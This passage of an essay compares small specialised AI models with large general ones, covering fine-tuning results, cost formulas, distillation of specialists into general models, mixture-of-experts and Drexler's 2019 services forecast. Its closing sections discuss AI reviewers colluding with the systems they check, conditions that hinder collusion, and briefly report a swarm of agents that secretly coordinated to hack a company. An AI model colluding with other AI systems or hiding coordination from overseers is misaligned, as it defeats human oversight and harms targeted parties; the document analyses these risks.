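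The scores by difficulty make this a real concern. On questions that needed one tool, the small model passed 78.5% and ChatGPT 33.0%. On the hardest questions, which combined several tools, the small model passed 80.0% and ChatGPT 5.0%. Since the small model did no worse on the hardest questions, it may have learned what a passing answer looks like. Jhandi and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse with other tools. Fine-tuning can teach more general skills, though. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), small models fine-tuned on one collection also did better than their untuned versions on outside tests.

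Three other examples come from companies that sell related products, and what each company chose as a rival matters a great deal:

- Wiz's *Lean and Mean* describes a 1-billion-parameter model that finds passwords and keys left in computer code. About 86% of the items it flagged were real, and it found 82% of all those present. The security company reports an improvement over hand-written search patterns, not over large models.
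- NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models to Optimize Code Review Accuracy* describes an 8-billion-parameter model that rates how serious a programming error is. Fine-tuning made it over 18% more accurate, enough to beat two general models with 70 and 340 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote its training examples and later judged the quality of its explanations.
- Together AI's *Fine-Tuning Small Open-Source LLMs to Outperform Large Closed-Source Models* (2025) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes 60% better than Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already about 25% better than Sonnet 4, so the lead over the best general model tested was about 28%.

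Parsed, the company that built the note-writing model, scored it with its own marking scheme, which it had also used to prepare the training data. A model trained towards a marking scheme should do well on it, so the result is weak evidence about clinical notes in general. The result may still be useful to a customer whose own doctors helped write the scheme.

Heidi Health, which makes software for clinicians, reports a more modest result. Its fine-tuned model for looking up medical evidence won 49.9% of comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the general model it was replacing. If the specialised model is cheaper, a tie like this is enough to justify it economically.

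### Reading documents in Brazilian Portuguese

*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), from the Brazilian company Dharma-AI, gives a much more detailed comparison. It describes two models that turn images of pages into text. The team tested both on 496 pages of Brazilian Portuguese, including handwriting and legal documents. The score has a maximum of 1 and is the average of two measures of agreement with a reference text, one based on characters and the other on word sequences.

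| System | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DharmaOCR Full, 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuned for these documents | 0.925 |
| DharmaOCR Lite, 3 billion parameters | Fine-tuned for these documents | 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Small general model | 0.839 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Large general model | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Large general model | 0.820 |
| GPT-5.4 | Large general model | 0.750 |
| Google Vision | Text-reading service | 0.686 |
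| Amazon Textract | Text-reading service | 0.618 |

Google and Amazon built the services in the bottom two rows for reading text, yet both services did worse than the large general models. Specialisation alone is not enough, because a specialised system also has to suit its user's documents.

DharmaOCR Lite went through two rounds of specialisation. It began as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general model that scored 0.549. Another company, Nanonets, had fine-tuned a model of this type to read many kinds of documents, which raised the score to 0.791. Cardoso and colleagues trained that version further on 39,680 pages of their own, mostly in Portuguese, and it reached 0.921. They then stored its weights less precisely to make it faster, which lowered the score to 0.911. When they skipped the first round and fine-tuned the general model directly, it scored 0.819, below Claude's score.

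A language model sometimes gets stuck repeating the same words until it reaches its length limit, which raises cost and lowers quality. In part of the Portuguese training, Cardoso and colleagues showed the model pairs of good and bad transcriptions, with many such loops among the bad ones, and trained it to prefer the good ones. The share of pages with loops fell from 1.61% to 0.20%. In one of their collections, avoiding loops would have cut the total running time by 42%.

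The company designed the test, although 413 of the pages came from existing public collections. It also chose which versions to release partly by their scores on this test, which could slightly inflate their scores. A larger concern is that an untuned general model with 7 billion parameters scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 (third row of the table), so the test seems to measure little of what makes Claude the stronger model elsewhere. Some of DharmaOCR's lead may come from learning how the reference texts arrange a page rather than from reading more accurately, though this is still useful to customers who want pages arranged that way.

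Cardoso and colleagues report that DharmaOCR Lite costs about one fifty-second as much as Claude. They calculated its cost from the time it takes to read a page and the price of renting a GPU:

cost per page = seconds per page × hourly price / 3,600

At 1.464 seconds per page and about $2.24 an hour, running the specialised model costs $0.0009 a page, which implies about $0.047 a page for Claude. As they point out, this compares the running cost of one model with the retail price of another. Claude's price also has to cover its developer's research, staff and profit.

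The formula assumes that the GPU is always busy. One GPU could read about 21 million pages a year at this speed. A firm that rented it all year to read two million pages would pay about a cent per page, and Claude would then be only about five times as expensive. The firm could avoid much of this waste by saving up its pages and renting the GPU for a few hours at a time, but not if it needed each page read immediately. *GPU Management*, an article from DharmaOCR's makers, acknowledges that owning GPUs has the same problem. The purchase price stays the same however little a firm uses them.

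### Small models and domain-trained models

DharmaOCR Lite is both small and trained for its domain, so its success doesn't show which of the two matters. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) separates size from specialised training in a study of eye images. It compares RETFound, a 303-million-parameter model trained on images of the retina, with networks about a tenth of its size that were first trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The researchers fine-tuned all of them in the same way for four medical tasks.

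| Task | Best compact network | Best RETFound model |
|---|---|---|
| Sort cross-sectional scans into eight categories | 97.96% | 97.29% |
| Grade diabetic macular oedema (swelling in the central retina) | 99.24% | 99.06% |
| Detect glaucoma | 93.19% | 92.57% |
| Grade diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels) | 69.61% | 71.15% |

The compact networks did better on three tasks, but by less than one percentage point each time. For macular oedema, the whole dataset contained 2,264 images, so the difference is at most four images. Isztl and colleagues trained each network once and reported its best result during training, so chance may have affected the results. For glaucoma, RETFound did better on two other measures of performance. It is fairer to call these three tasks a draw than a win for the compact networks. Even a draw is a disappointing result for RETFound, which has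 about 11 times as many parameters and needed its own training on retinal images.

Isztl and colleagues suggest that specialised early training helps most when the differences between categories are subtle and some categories are rare. Retinopathy grading fits that description, but it is a single task, and RETFound's lead there was only 1.5 points.

General early training made a much larger difference. On retinopathy, the compact network that scored 69.61% scored only 55.58% when it started from random weights, even though the dataset had more than 143,000 images. Training on everyday photographs evidently helped the network a lot with examining eyes, which counts against strong specialisation.

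A model's size and its specialisation are separate factors in its cost. BloombergGPT was large and trained partly for finance, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B is small and general. Most of the saving in running costs comes from a model's small size. Specialised training helps reduce those costs when it makes a small model good enough to replace a large one, as it did for DharmaOCR Lite.

### When a specialist pays for itself

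Building a specialist costs money before it saves any. The number of pages a firm must process to recover that money is:

break-even pages = cost of building / (general model's price per page − specialist's cost per page)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm can build a specialised model for $50,000 and run it for $0.0002 a page, while a general model costs $0.01 a page. The specialised model saves $0.0098 a page, so the firm recovers the $50,000 after about 5.1 million pages. If the general model's price falls to $0.002 a page, the saving shrinks to $0.0018 and the firm needs about 28 million pages to recover the $50,000.

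At the original prices, a firm that reads two million pages a year would recover the cost of its specialist model in about two and a half years. If both prices halve every year instead, the firm saves $19,600 in the first year, $9,800 in the second and $4,900 in the third. Its total savings never reach $39,200, so the firm never recovers that cost, even though the specialist is always 50 times cheaper to run. To break even, the firm would need to read more than about 2.55 million pages a year, or a volume that grows as prices fall.

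Prices for a given quality have fallen even faster in some cases. On a test of writing medical notes by the evaluation company Vals AI, the general model MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 85.28% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.32%. MiMo costs $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, while Claude costs $5 and $25, or 36 to 89 times as much. MiMo's price advantage is comparable to DharmaOCR Lite's advantage over Claude Opus 4.6, and customers can use MiMo without building anything.

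In *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones*, the security writer Miessler (2026) expects that businesses will normally use smaller, cheaper models that are still general and receive what they need to know about each job as context. Miessler argues that jobs such as sorting email look narrow but draw on broad experience. For example, an email about a cancelled flight may be urgent for one recipient and irrelevant to another. Miessler gives no measurements, and the argument works better for email than for copying text from a page, which requires less judgement.

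The break-even formula leaves out the cost of maintaining a specialist, including any retraining when the documents change. A customer of a general model can switch to a better one as soon as it appears. But a specialist can run on the firm's own machines, so a hospital or bank doesn't have to send private documents to another company. Such a customer might pay for a specialist that never breaks even on price, although a small general model that runs locally would also protect its documents.

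### Dependence on large models

Developers train many small specialised models by distilling large general ones. DharmaOCR trained on transcriptions generated by Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama 4 model, and people checked a sample of them. NVIDIA used GPT-4 as the teacher model for its code reviewer. The method that NVIDIA's researchers recommend for agents also starts with a large model's answers. If developers stopped improving large models, there would eventually be no better models from which to distil small ones.

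An advocate of specialists can concede this and still argue that the industry spends too much on scale and too little on turning large models into cheap, useful small ones. But an advocate who retreats to this argument about spending gives up the stronger claim that specialists could replace general models altogether.

Training on tens of thousands of consistent examples can make a small model more reliable at one job than its general-purpose teacher. DharmaOCR scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than the Claude and Gemini models that labelled its training data. This approach works best when the teachers are already right most of the time and people or other models can spot many of their mistakes. It is much less promising for problems that no teacher can solve.

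Distillation also affects who pays to develop large models. If small models took over most routine work, the developers of large models would have to recover their training costs from fewer requests. They might charge more for difficult work, or sell small models themselves. Either way, the low price of a distilled model does not cover the full cost of producing the knowledge it contains.

The language models in these examples also started from the weights of general models, so the examples support weak specialisation and are compatible with weak scaling. DharmaOCR's result counts against strong scaling, at least until a newer general model does better on the same pages, but it doesn't support strong specialisation.

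### Routing and shares of the work

A firm can use small and large models together. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default, with large ones as a fallback for complex reasoning, very long documents and decisions that affect safety. Such a system needs a router to separate the two kinds of request.

Routing can itself be a job for a small specialised model. CodeRabbit's *Teaching NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to route code reviews* describes how the company, which sells automated code reviews, fine-tuned a small model as a router for less than $100. The new router was about 4% more accurate than the GPT model it replaced, and its estimated running cost was about half as much. CodeRabbit worked with NVIDIA on the project and judged the answers by its own routing policy, so the accuracy figure measures how well the router follows that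 policy, not how much routing improves the reviews.

CodeRabbit also divides the work within a single review, using a small NVIDIA model to summarise the background to a code change and then large models from OpenAI and Anthropic to look for errors. This division fits the known weaknesses of small models. *EffGen* (2026), which describes software for building agents from small models, cites earlier tests in which open models fell behind commercial ones mainly at following instructions and planning several steps ahead. The software raised success rates by 13.2% for models with 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.0% for models with 32 billion, so well-designed software around a model can make up for part of the difference in size.

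NVIDIA's researchers examined three open-source agents and estimated the share of requests that specialised small models could handle reliably. They did not test these estimates by replacing the models. The last two columns below show what the estimates would mean for spending if all requests were equally long and the small models were 30 times cheaper, the top of the researchers' range.

| Agent | Requests small models could handle | Total cost compared with using only a large model | Share of spending that still goes to the large model |
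|---|---|---|---|
| Open Operator, which automates office workflows | 40% | 61% | 98% |
| MetaGPT, which imitates a software company | 60% | 42% | 95% |
| Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen | 70% | 32% | 93% |

Small models would handle most of the requests in two of the three agents, but the large model would still account for more than 90% of the spending in all three. Even if the small models were free, MetaGPT's costs could not fall below 40% of their current level, because the large model would still handle the difficult requests.

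Practice in 2025 was further from the specialists' forecast. NVIDIA's researchers wrote that agents usually sent all their requests, even simple ones, to a single large general model. They attributed this to earlier investment in data centres for large models, tests that reward general ability, and a lack of publicity for small models. Judging by the break-even calculation, another reason may be that many firms have too few requests of any one kind to recover the cost of a specialised model.

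## Specialist models used to build general ones

Small specialists such as DharmaOCR learn from the answers of large general models. Developers of large general models also use distillation in the opposite direction, training several specialists, each for one kind of work, and then merging them into a single general model.

### DeepSeek's specialists

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version of this method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on its general model of that name. The method had four steps:

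1. DeepSeek took one general model that had finished its initial training on broad data.
2. It trained separate copies of this model for different domains, using large amounts of reinforcement learning. The domains included mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of agent task, one of which was searching the web.
3. The specialists generated training examples in their own domains. Some examples contained long reasoning and others went straight to the answer.
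4. DeepSeek trained the final model on all these examples. It then gave the model further reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together, because models that learn such skills one after another tend to forget the earlier ones.

Because they all started from the same general model, the specialists were adapted general models.

According to DeepSeek, a model trained on the specialists' examples performed "only marginally below" the specialists, and later reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. The company gives no figures for this claim, but it does give figures for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version whose reinforcement learning covered only reasoning tasks and which was allowed to write longer answers.

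| Test | DeepSeek-V3.2 (tokens per answer) | Speciale (tokens per answer) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, school mathematics | 93.1% (16,000) | 96.0% (23,000) |
| HMMT February 2025, school mathematics | 92.5% (19,000) | 99.2% (27,000) |
| IMOAnswerBench, olympiad mathematics | 78.3% (27,000) | 84.5% (45,000) |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 83.3% (16,000) | 88.7% (27,000) |

Speciale did better than the official model on all four tests but wrote about 1.4 to 1.7 times as much text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of narrower training from that of longer answers. DeepSeek says it imposed stricter length limits on the official model to reduce cost and delay.

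### Learning from specialists one token at a time

DeepSeek kept the specialists for its next general model but changed how it merged them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist teachers.

In the older method, the final model studied answers that the specialists had written. It could learn what a good answer looks like but got little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes the answer itself. A specialist in that domain then reads the answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. In its simplest form, the training signal for a token is:

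signal = log(specialist's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the specialist would have given it 80%. The signal is +0.47, and training makes the student more likely to write that token in similar places. If the specialist would have given it 10%, the signal is −1.61, and training makes the token less likely. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning might only give feedback on whether the whole answer was right. DeepSeek used a more computationally demanding version that compares the probabilities of all possible tokens, because it found that this made training steadier.

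Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared this method with the alternatives. They started with a 30-billion-parameter model and trained specialists in mathematics, following instructions and software engineering. They scored each way of combining the three skills by how much of the specialists' improvement it kept:

score = (combined model − starting model) / (specialist − starting model)

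| Way of combining the skills | Average score |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from the specialists | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all three domains together, without specialists | 88% |
| Adding up the changes in the specialists' weights | 86% |
| Training on the specialists' answers | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

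Training one model on everything together worked fairly well, so temporary specialisation was helpful but not essential. The six-percentage-point advantage is also uncertain, because the researchers were testing their own method and may have tuned it more carefully than the others. The student needed far fewer training examples than the jointly trained model, but that count excludes the examples used to train the specialists.

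Ma and colleagues also report results for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The merged model scored higher than its specialists on five of seven tests. Its largest loss was 2.2 points, on a test of following instructions. With losses that small, a customer would have little reason to want the separate specialists.

### Other procedures in 2026

Other developers of open models used the same general idea but changed the teachers or the way of merging them. *GLM-5* (2026) trained one model in several stages, then used copies saved after the earlier stages as teachers to restore skills it had lost. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) first trained the student on examples from two specialists, then used on-policy distillation to close the remaining gap with the specialists' performance.

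NVIDIA found that some skills improved within a few steps of distillation and then got worse. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a two-stage process. In the first stage, 60% of the prompts went to the specialists in reasoning and agent tasks. In the second, NVIDIA stopped using those two specialists and concentrated on chat and vision, while training the model to stay close to what it had already learned about the other tasks.

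*K2-Horizon* (2026) merged its specialists' weights directly. Its developers trained specialists largely for practical reasons. Each specialist takes less computing power to train, and different teams can work on different specialists with their own settings. They acknowledged that training on all domains together has a major advantage, since a skill learned in one domain is immediately available in the others. They chose specialists partly to learn more about each domain before attempting mixed training. Specialisation in training may therefore reflect how a company divides its work as much as any conflict between the tasks.

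A merged model usually performs somewhat worse than the separate specialists. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a slight loss as inevitable and attributes it to limited capacity and interference between domains. If this is right, strong scaling narrowly fails for these tasks, because the best system for each one is a specialist that the developer never releases. Weak scaling holds, since all the specialists are adapted general models.

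The loss can also be large. In tests on medicine, law, finance and instruction following reported in *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026), ordinary on-policy distillation recovered only 47% of the specialists' gains on average, and the score on medical exam questions fell from 68.8% to 62.9%. Other versions of the method recovered between 66% and 88%. With a weaker starting model, the ordinary method reduced the medical score from 44.1% to 5.2%. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form.

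### Skills that merging did not transfer

A merged model can match its specialists on the tasks they trained for and still be less general than it seems. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested this mostly with student models with 8 billion parameters. They trained specialists on three collections of mathematics problems and merged the specialists in different combinations. The merged models did well on tests similar to the training problems, but on harder contest problems they scored 11.2 percentage points below the model they started from.

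Narrow training data seem to have caused this loss. Merging was not the main cause, since models trained by reinforcement learning on the same mixtures of problems lost 15.7 points, and the specialists also got worse at the harder problems. When the researchers used a stronger teacher and replaced a tenth of a narrow training set with more varied problems, the student did better than the starting model on all five tests.

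The researchers also tested tasks that require two skills at once. One student model learned programming from one teacher and how to use long documents from another. It improved on separate tests of each skill, but its score on questions about long pieces of code stayed at 44%, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%. The teachers were outside models, not specialists made from the student, so the student may have been too small to match them.

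This result matters because combining skills is one of the main reasons to want a general model. A lawyer might need a model to find a clause in a long contract and calculate what it would cost a client. If merging gives a model both skills without the ability to use them together, it behaves more like two specialists stored in one set of weights. Developers of the largest models train on much more varied tasks, which may prevent this, but good scores on separate tests of each skill can't show that a model is able to combine them.

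### How a specialist's training affects its student

DeepSeek's specialists learned mostly from tasks with a reward. In many fields, developers have only questions and correct answers, because recording how an expert reasoned is expensive. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a specialist trained on such data is used to teach another model how to reason.

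The difficulty is that several lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer:

probability of the correct answer = sum of the probabilities of all lines of reasoning that lead to it

Suppose one chemistry specialist reaches the correct answer by sound reasoning 80% of the time and by a shortcut 10% of the time, while another uses sound reasoning 10% of the time and the shortcut 80% of the time. Both score 90%, but they would teach a student very different habits.

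Tu and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, and trained specialists in chemistry, physics and multilingual tasks. They used three training methods. One updated all the weights, another only a small adapter, and the third only some of the layers. Each specialist then generated reasoning and answers for a set of questions. The researchers discarded examples with wrong answers and trained new student models on equal numbers of the rest, with the same settings each time. Any difference between students in the same domain therefore had to come from the specialists' examples.

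The students closely reproduced their specialists' balance between ability in the target domain and general ability outside it. Across 27 evaluations, the rank correlation between specialists and students was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. The evaluations came from only nine specialist-student pairs, so they are not all independent. The pattern also held when the student came from a different family of models.

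The researchers could adjust this balance by penalising a specialist for moving too far from the original model. A stronger penalty preserved more general ability but reduced precision in the domain, and the specialists' students showed the same trade-off. A developer who trains a specialist too narrowly may therefore pass its weaknesses on to the general model, even though that model never receives the specialist's weights.

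### Are the "experts" in a mixture of experts specialists?

As a mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek-V4 also contains "experts" of a different kind, which are blocks of weights inside one network. The larger version has 61 layers, each with 384 of these blocks and one more that processes every token. The router selects six of the 384 in each layer for each token, so the model uses about 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token.

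Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model is only one part of one layer and can't answer a question by itself, although people often describe the model as a team of specialists, with one expert for law and another for medicine. The experts learn together during training, and developers usually don't assign them subjects. Developers also train the router to avoid overusing any expert, which limits how far the experts can divide the work by subject.

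Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, measured how much the division of work depends on subject. They gave several models texts and problems from nine collections and recorded which experts the routers chose. One of their measures is:

isolation = 1 − average similarity between the experts used for this subject and those used for the others

A score of 0 means a model uses the same experts in the same proportions for every subject. A score of 1 means the subject shares no experts with the others.

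| Model | Medicine | Law | Mathematics | Finance | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

None of the models has separate sets of experts for law and medicine, but the choice of experts depends on the subject, especially in Qwen3. Another measure shows how unevenly a model uses its experts within one subject. If the researchers used natural logarithms, Qwen3's score for medicine is the same as if it divided the work equally among 37% of its experts. The equivalent for DeepSeek-R1 is 73%, so most of its experts take part in medical questions.

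These figures may also overstate the role of subject matter. Medical texts contain many words that rarely occur in contracts, so a router that reacted only to individual words would still appear to separate medicine from law. Wang, Lu and colleagues mention earlier work that linked experts to parts of speech, and warn that such patterns can make it hard to tell grammar from knowledge. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed rule assigns experts by token, regardless of subject, so the word "bank" goes to the same experts in a story about a river as in a financial report.

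Removing experts tests whether they are specialised more directly than counting how often a router chooses them. *DBES* cites experiments in which removing a few particularly important experts made the whole model fail, whereas removing an ordinary specialist in law would damage only its legal answers. At least some experts therefore seem to be necessary for every subject. Others may be more specialised, since Wang, Lu and colleagues report large gains in particular domains from concentrating training on the experts used most in those domains.

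A mixture of experts is thus weak evidence for specialisation, since no part of it could replace a medical or legal system.

### Specialised versions as products

Some specialised versions do reach customers, and general models later replace some of them. The original Codex, which OpenAI released in 2021, was a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on computer code. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew it for most customers and directed them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general model that had become good at programming. But OpenAI made another specialist model in 2025, when it had a stronger general model to start from. GPT-5-Codex is a version of GPT-5 with further training for software engineering.

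DeepSeek has moved some specialist functions into its general model. Speciale was a separate model for long reasoning, while DeepSeek-V4 lets users choose between three levels of reasoning within one model. The company trained different specialists for these levels and then merged them. DeepSeek-V4 also handles small jobs that support a conversation, such as deciding whether to search the web or writing a title. Chatbots usually give these jobs to a separate small model, which has to read the conversation again. DeepSeek-V4 can reuse calculations it has already made, which saves time, and developers don't have to maintain another model. The general model is therefore more economical for these jobs, even though they are narrow and repetitive.

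OpenAI continued to release specialised versions of its models in 2026. The heise article *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* describes the biology model as part of a strategy of building models for particular fields, following GPT-5.4-Cyber for computer security. OpenAI justified GPT-Rosalind mainly by its ability, but also restricted access, initially to approved business customers in the United States.

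Greater ability is probably the least lasting reason to keep a specialised version separate. A developer that has trained a better biology model can use it to teach the next general model, and the results for MiMo-V2-Flash suggest that the general model can lose little of the gain. Price can justify a separate version for longer. DeepSeek could have given every user Speciale's longer reasoning but preferred a cheaper default. Price becomes a weaker reason when one model can offer several levels of effort.

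Restricted access could last even if general models became as capable as specialist ones. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders, so a developer may want to offer the model's full abilities only to customers it has vetted. It could do this with a separate set of weights, or by giving approved customers fewer restrictions on the same general model. The lasting product might then be special access to a model that had no specialised training.

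In these cases, specialisation is mainly a stage in producing general models, and developers repeat it with each generation. It lets them improve several skills in parallel and then sell one model instead of ten. They may eventually drop this stage if they learn to train on all domains together without interference, as K2-Horizon's developers hope to do.

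## Drexler's forecast of AI services and many agents from one model

DeepSeek and other developers train temporary specialists and then merge them into one general model. In 2019, Drexler expected specialised systems to stay separate and work together. His *Reframing Superintelligence* appeared about a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, so there are now nearly eight years of progress to check it against. He attached no dates or probabilities to his main predictions, so whether some of them came true is a matter of judgement.

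### Services, research and agents

Drexler wrote that services such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design "will or readily could be" built as "substantially distinct computational systems", each drawing on narrower ones. The words "or readily could be" make this almost impossible to refute. He made a clearer claim when he wrote that "Generality is a challenge, not a default." He expected diminishing returns from extending one system to cover all human knowledge. He also thought it would be surprising if a single network architecture were best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating English into French.

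Drexler's prediction of specialised systems turned out to be wrong for work that is mostly language, code or mathematics. General models now use one set of weights to translate, write software and prove theorems. He was right about chess, weather and protein structures, where the best systems still have their own weights.

Drexler had reason for his doubts, since researchers at the time found it hard to make learning transfer even between similar games. But he also described a Google translation model that handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, no more than the version for a single pair, and came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair models. He took this as evidence that a system can have broad knowledge and still do one bounded job, but it was also an early sign that one set of weights could replace a dozen separate models.

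Drexler's prediction about AI research has been more accurate. He reasoned that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those involved in developing AI, and will therefore speed up its own development. No system would have to rewrite itself, because the work divides into loosely connected jobs, such as designing training algorithms, benchmarks and chips, and "none requires universal competence".

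Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) confirms that leading models now contribute to developing their successors. The project gave Claude agents a problem in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The website Live in the Future reports that nine agents closed 97% of a performance gap in five days, for about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23% in seven days. AI is therefore speeding up AI research by helping to build new versions, as Drexler expected, but he had pictured a collection of specialised tools, whereas these agents ran on a general model.

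Drexler titled one chapter "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He used "AGI agent" to mean a single system that improves itself and pursues broad goals in the world. He argued that a full range of services could do the tasks people want done, such as driving cars, proving theorems and building new services. He still thought somebody would probably build such an agent, "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to see it done.

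The agents of 2026 fall between Drexler's categories. They are general, but they mostly work on tasks that users set, and their weights normally stay fixed between releases. The agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had a single problem to solve, which is close to what he meant by a bounded service. Drexler was wrong about how hard generality would be to achieve. He expected AGI to need conceptual breakthroughs and services to grow out of ordinary research and development, but much of the generality came from making known kinds of networks larger and training them on more data.

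### What foundation models changed

Drexler's forecast is easiest to believe if developers train a new system for each task. Foundation models made that wasteful. If n is the number of tasks, the two approaches cost:

separate training = n × (cost of one specialist)

shared training = (cost of the general model) + n × (cost of adapting it)

In a hypothetical case, a specialist costs $1 billion to train, a general model costs $5 billion, and adapting the general model to a task costs $10 million. A hundred specialists would then cost $100 billion, while one general model adapted to a hundred tasks would cost $6 billion. The general model is cheaper for six or more tasks, if the adapted versions work as well as the specialists would.

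This also changes when AI takes over tasks. With separate training, nobody would spend $1 billion to automate a task worth $50 million. Once a general model exists, automating the same task costs $10 million, which makes it profitable. Many tasks become worth automating at about the same time, instead of one by one as each becomes valuable enough to justify its own training run. Because few companies can afford the initial $5 billion, all of these services come to depend on a handful of developers.

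Drexler's framework can accommodate much of this. He wrote that automated research was compatible with strong centralisation, and he understood that agents doing similar tasks could reduce the time and cost of training by pooling their experience. If N self-driving cars share what they record, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time, and each car bears 1/N of the training cost. Foundation models extend this sharing to tasks as different as translation and programming, which he had expected to gain little from being learned together.

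AI services derived from one general model still specialise, mainly because small models are cheaper to run and each job needs its own context. But these services can also inherit the general model's faults, which matters for the safety argument Drexler based on his forecast.

### Which safety conclusions need separate weights

Some of that argument depends only on tasks being bounded. A translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. However intelligent it is, it gains nothing from preserving itself or acquiring resources, as a system with open-ended goals might. Drexler contrasted this with a system that has internet access and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system might manipulate the news or crash a power grid to profit from falling share prices. The two systems differ in their goals, whether or not they share weights,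 so a general model that translates a sentence can also be safe in this sense.

Other conclusions do need separate weights. Drexler mentioned limiting what a system knows as a way to limit what it can do. A model that was never trained on virology would be of little help to someone designing a virus. A general model that has learned virology may refuse to help, but the knowledge is still in its weights.

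He also wanted AI systems to check each other, with some proposing answers and others looking for faults. The checkers might collude with the proposers, so Drexler listed five conditions that make collusion harder. Some of these conditions are much easier than others for copies of one model to meet.

| Condition | Can copies of one model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Many systems would have to take part | In number, yes, but the copies may all respond in the same way |
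| A single defector is enough to ruin the plan | Yes, if any one critic can block an answer |
| The systems have different histories and opposed objectives | Partly, since their instructions can differ but their training is the same |
| Each decision is made once, mostly unseen by the others | Yes, if each copy starts afresh |
| The systems don't share knowledge of their situation | Partly, since a copy can guess how another copy will reason |

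Even without collusion, copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss an error with probability p, and r is the correlation between their misses. Then:

probability that both miss it = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two AI reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. If they always miss the same errors, both miss 10%, so the second reviewer adds nothing. A firm that wants an independent second opinion therefore has a reason to buy it from a different developer, even if that developer's model is slightly worse.

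Drexler concluded that collusion "can readily be avoided" if designers build in enough diversity, but they don't always do so. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. Ngo had raised a related objection soon after the forecast appeared, in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), which uses Drexler's abbreviation for his model, comprehensive AI services. Ngo agreed that services would become superhuman in many ways before any single AI did, but thought Drexler underestimated how far they might converge into something like one agent with goals.

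### One AI or millions?

By 2023, millions of people were using copies of GPT-4, and people who had followed Drexler's forecast disagreed about whether this made it right. One side held that there were only a handful of AIs, because every copy of GPT-4 had the same weights, the same knowledge from training and much the same values, and an upgrade replaced all of them at once. On this view, nothing would divide the copies into factions, and the field had produced a few large models from a few large companies instead of interchangeable modules.

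The other side replied that each copy answered its own user without coordinating with the rest, and that different instructions could make the copies behave quite differently. Human assistants can also do many kinds of work, and they are still separate people.

GPT-4 can be accurately described as one system or as many, and the more useful description depends on the question. If the question is about a flaw in the weights, GPT-4 counts as one system, because every copy has the flaw. If it is about what information an assistant has on a particular lease, each conversation counts separately. The danger that AI systems might act together against people depends on whether the copies can communicate and whether they have the same goals.

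A critic of Drexler's forecast said that the world would somewhat resemble the one he described if different companies owned millions of different fine-tuned versions of the largest models. The critic saw no sign of this, except among smaller models, and offered to bet against it.

On those terms, the critic seems to be ahead. Companies such as Dharma-AI own fine-tuned models, but these are small ones with downloadable weights. Specialised versions of the largest models, such as GPT-5-Codex and GPT-Rosalind, mostly belong to the companies that made the originals. Customers can still specialise the systems around those models. If the bet had counted such systems, as the weak form of the specialisation prediction does, the critic would probably be behind.

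### Why people specialise and copies might not

A more radical argument against a lasting division of labour is that AI systems have fewer of the limits that make people specialise. People learn slowly, live for a limited time and cannot copy what they know. A lawyer, for example, would need years of training to become a surgeon. Contracts, prices and professions let people combine skills that no one person could acquire. But when one copy of an AI model learns something, its developer can give the new weights to all the other copies. There might then be little reason for copies of one model to trade with each other.

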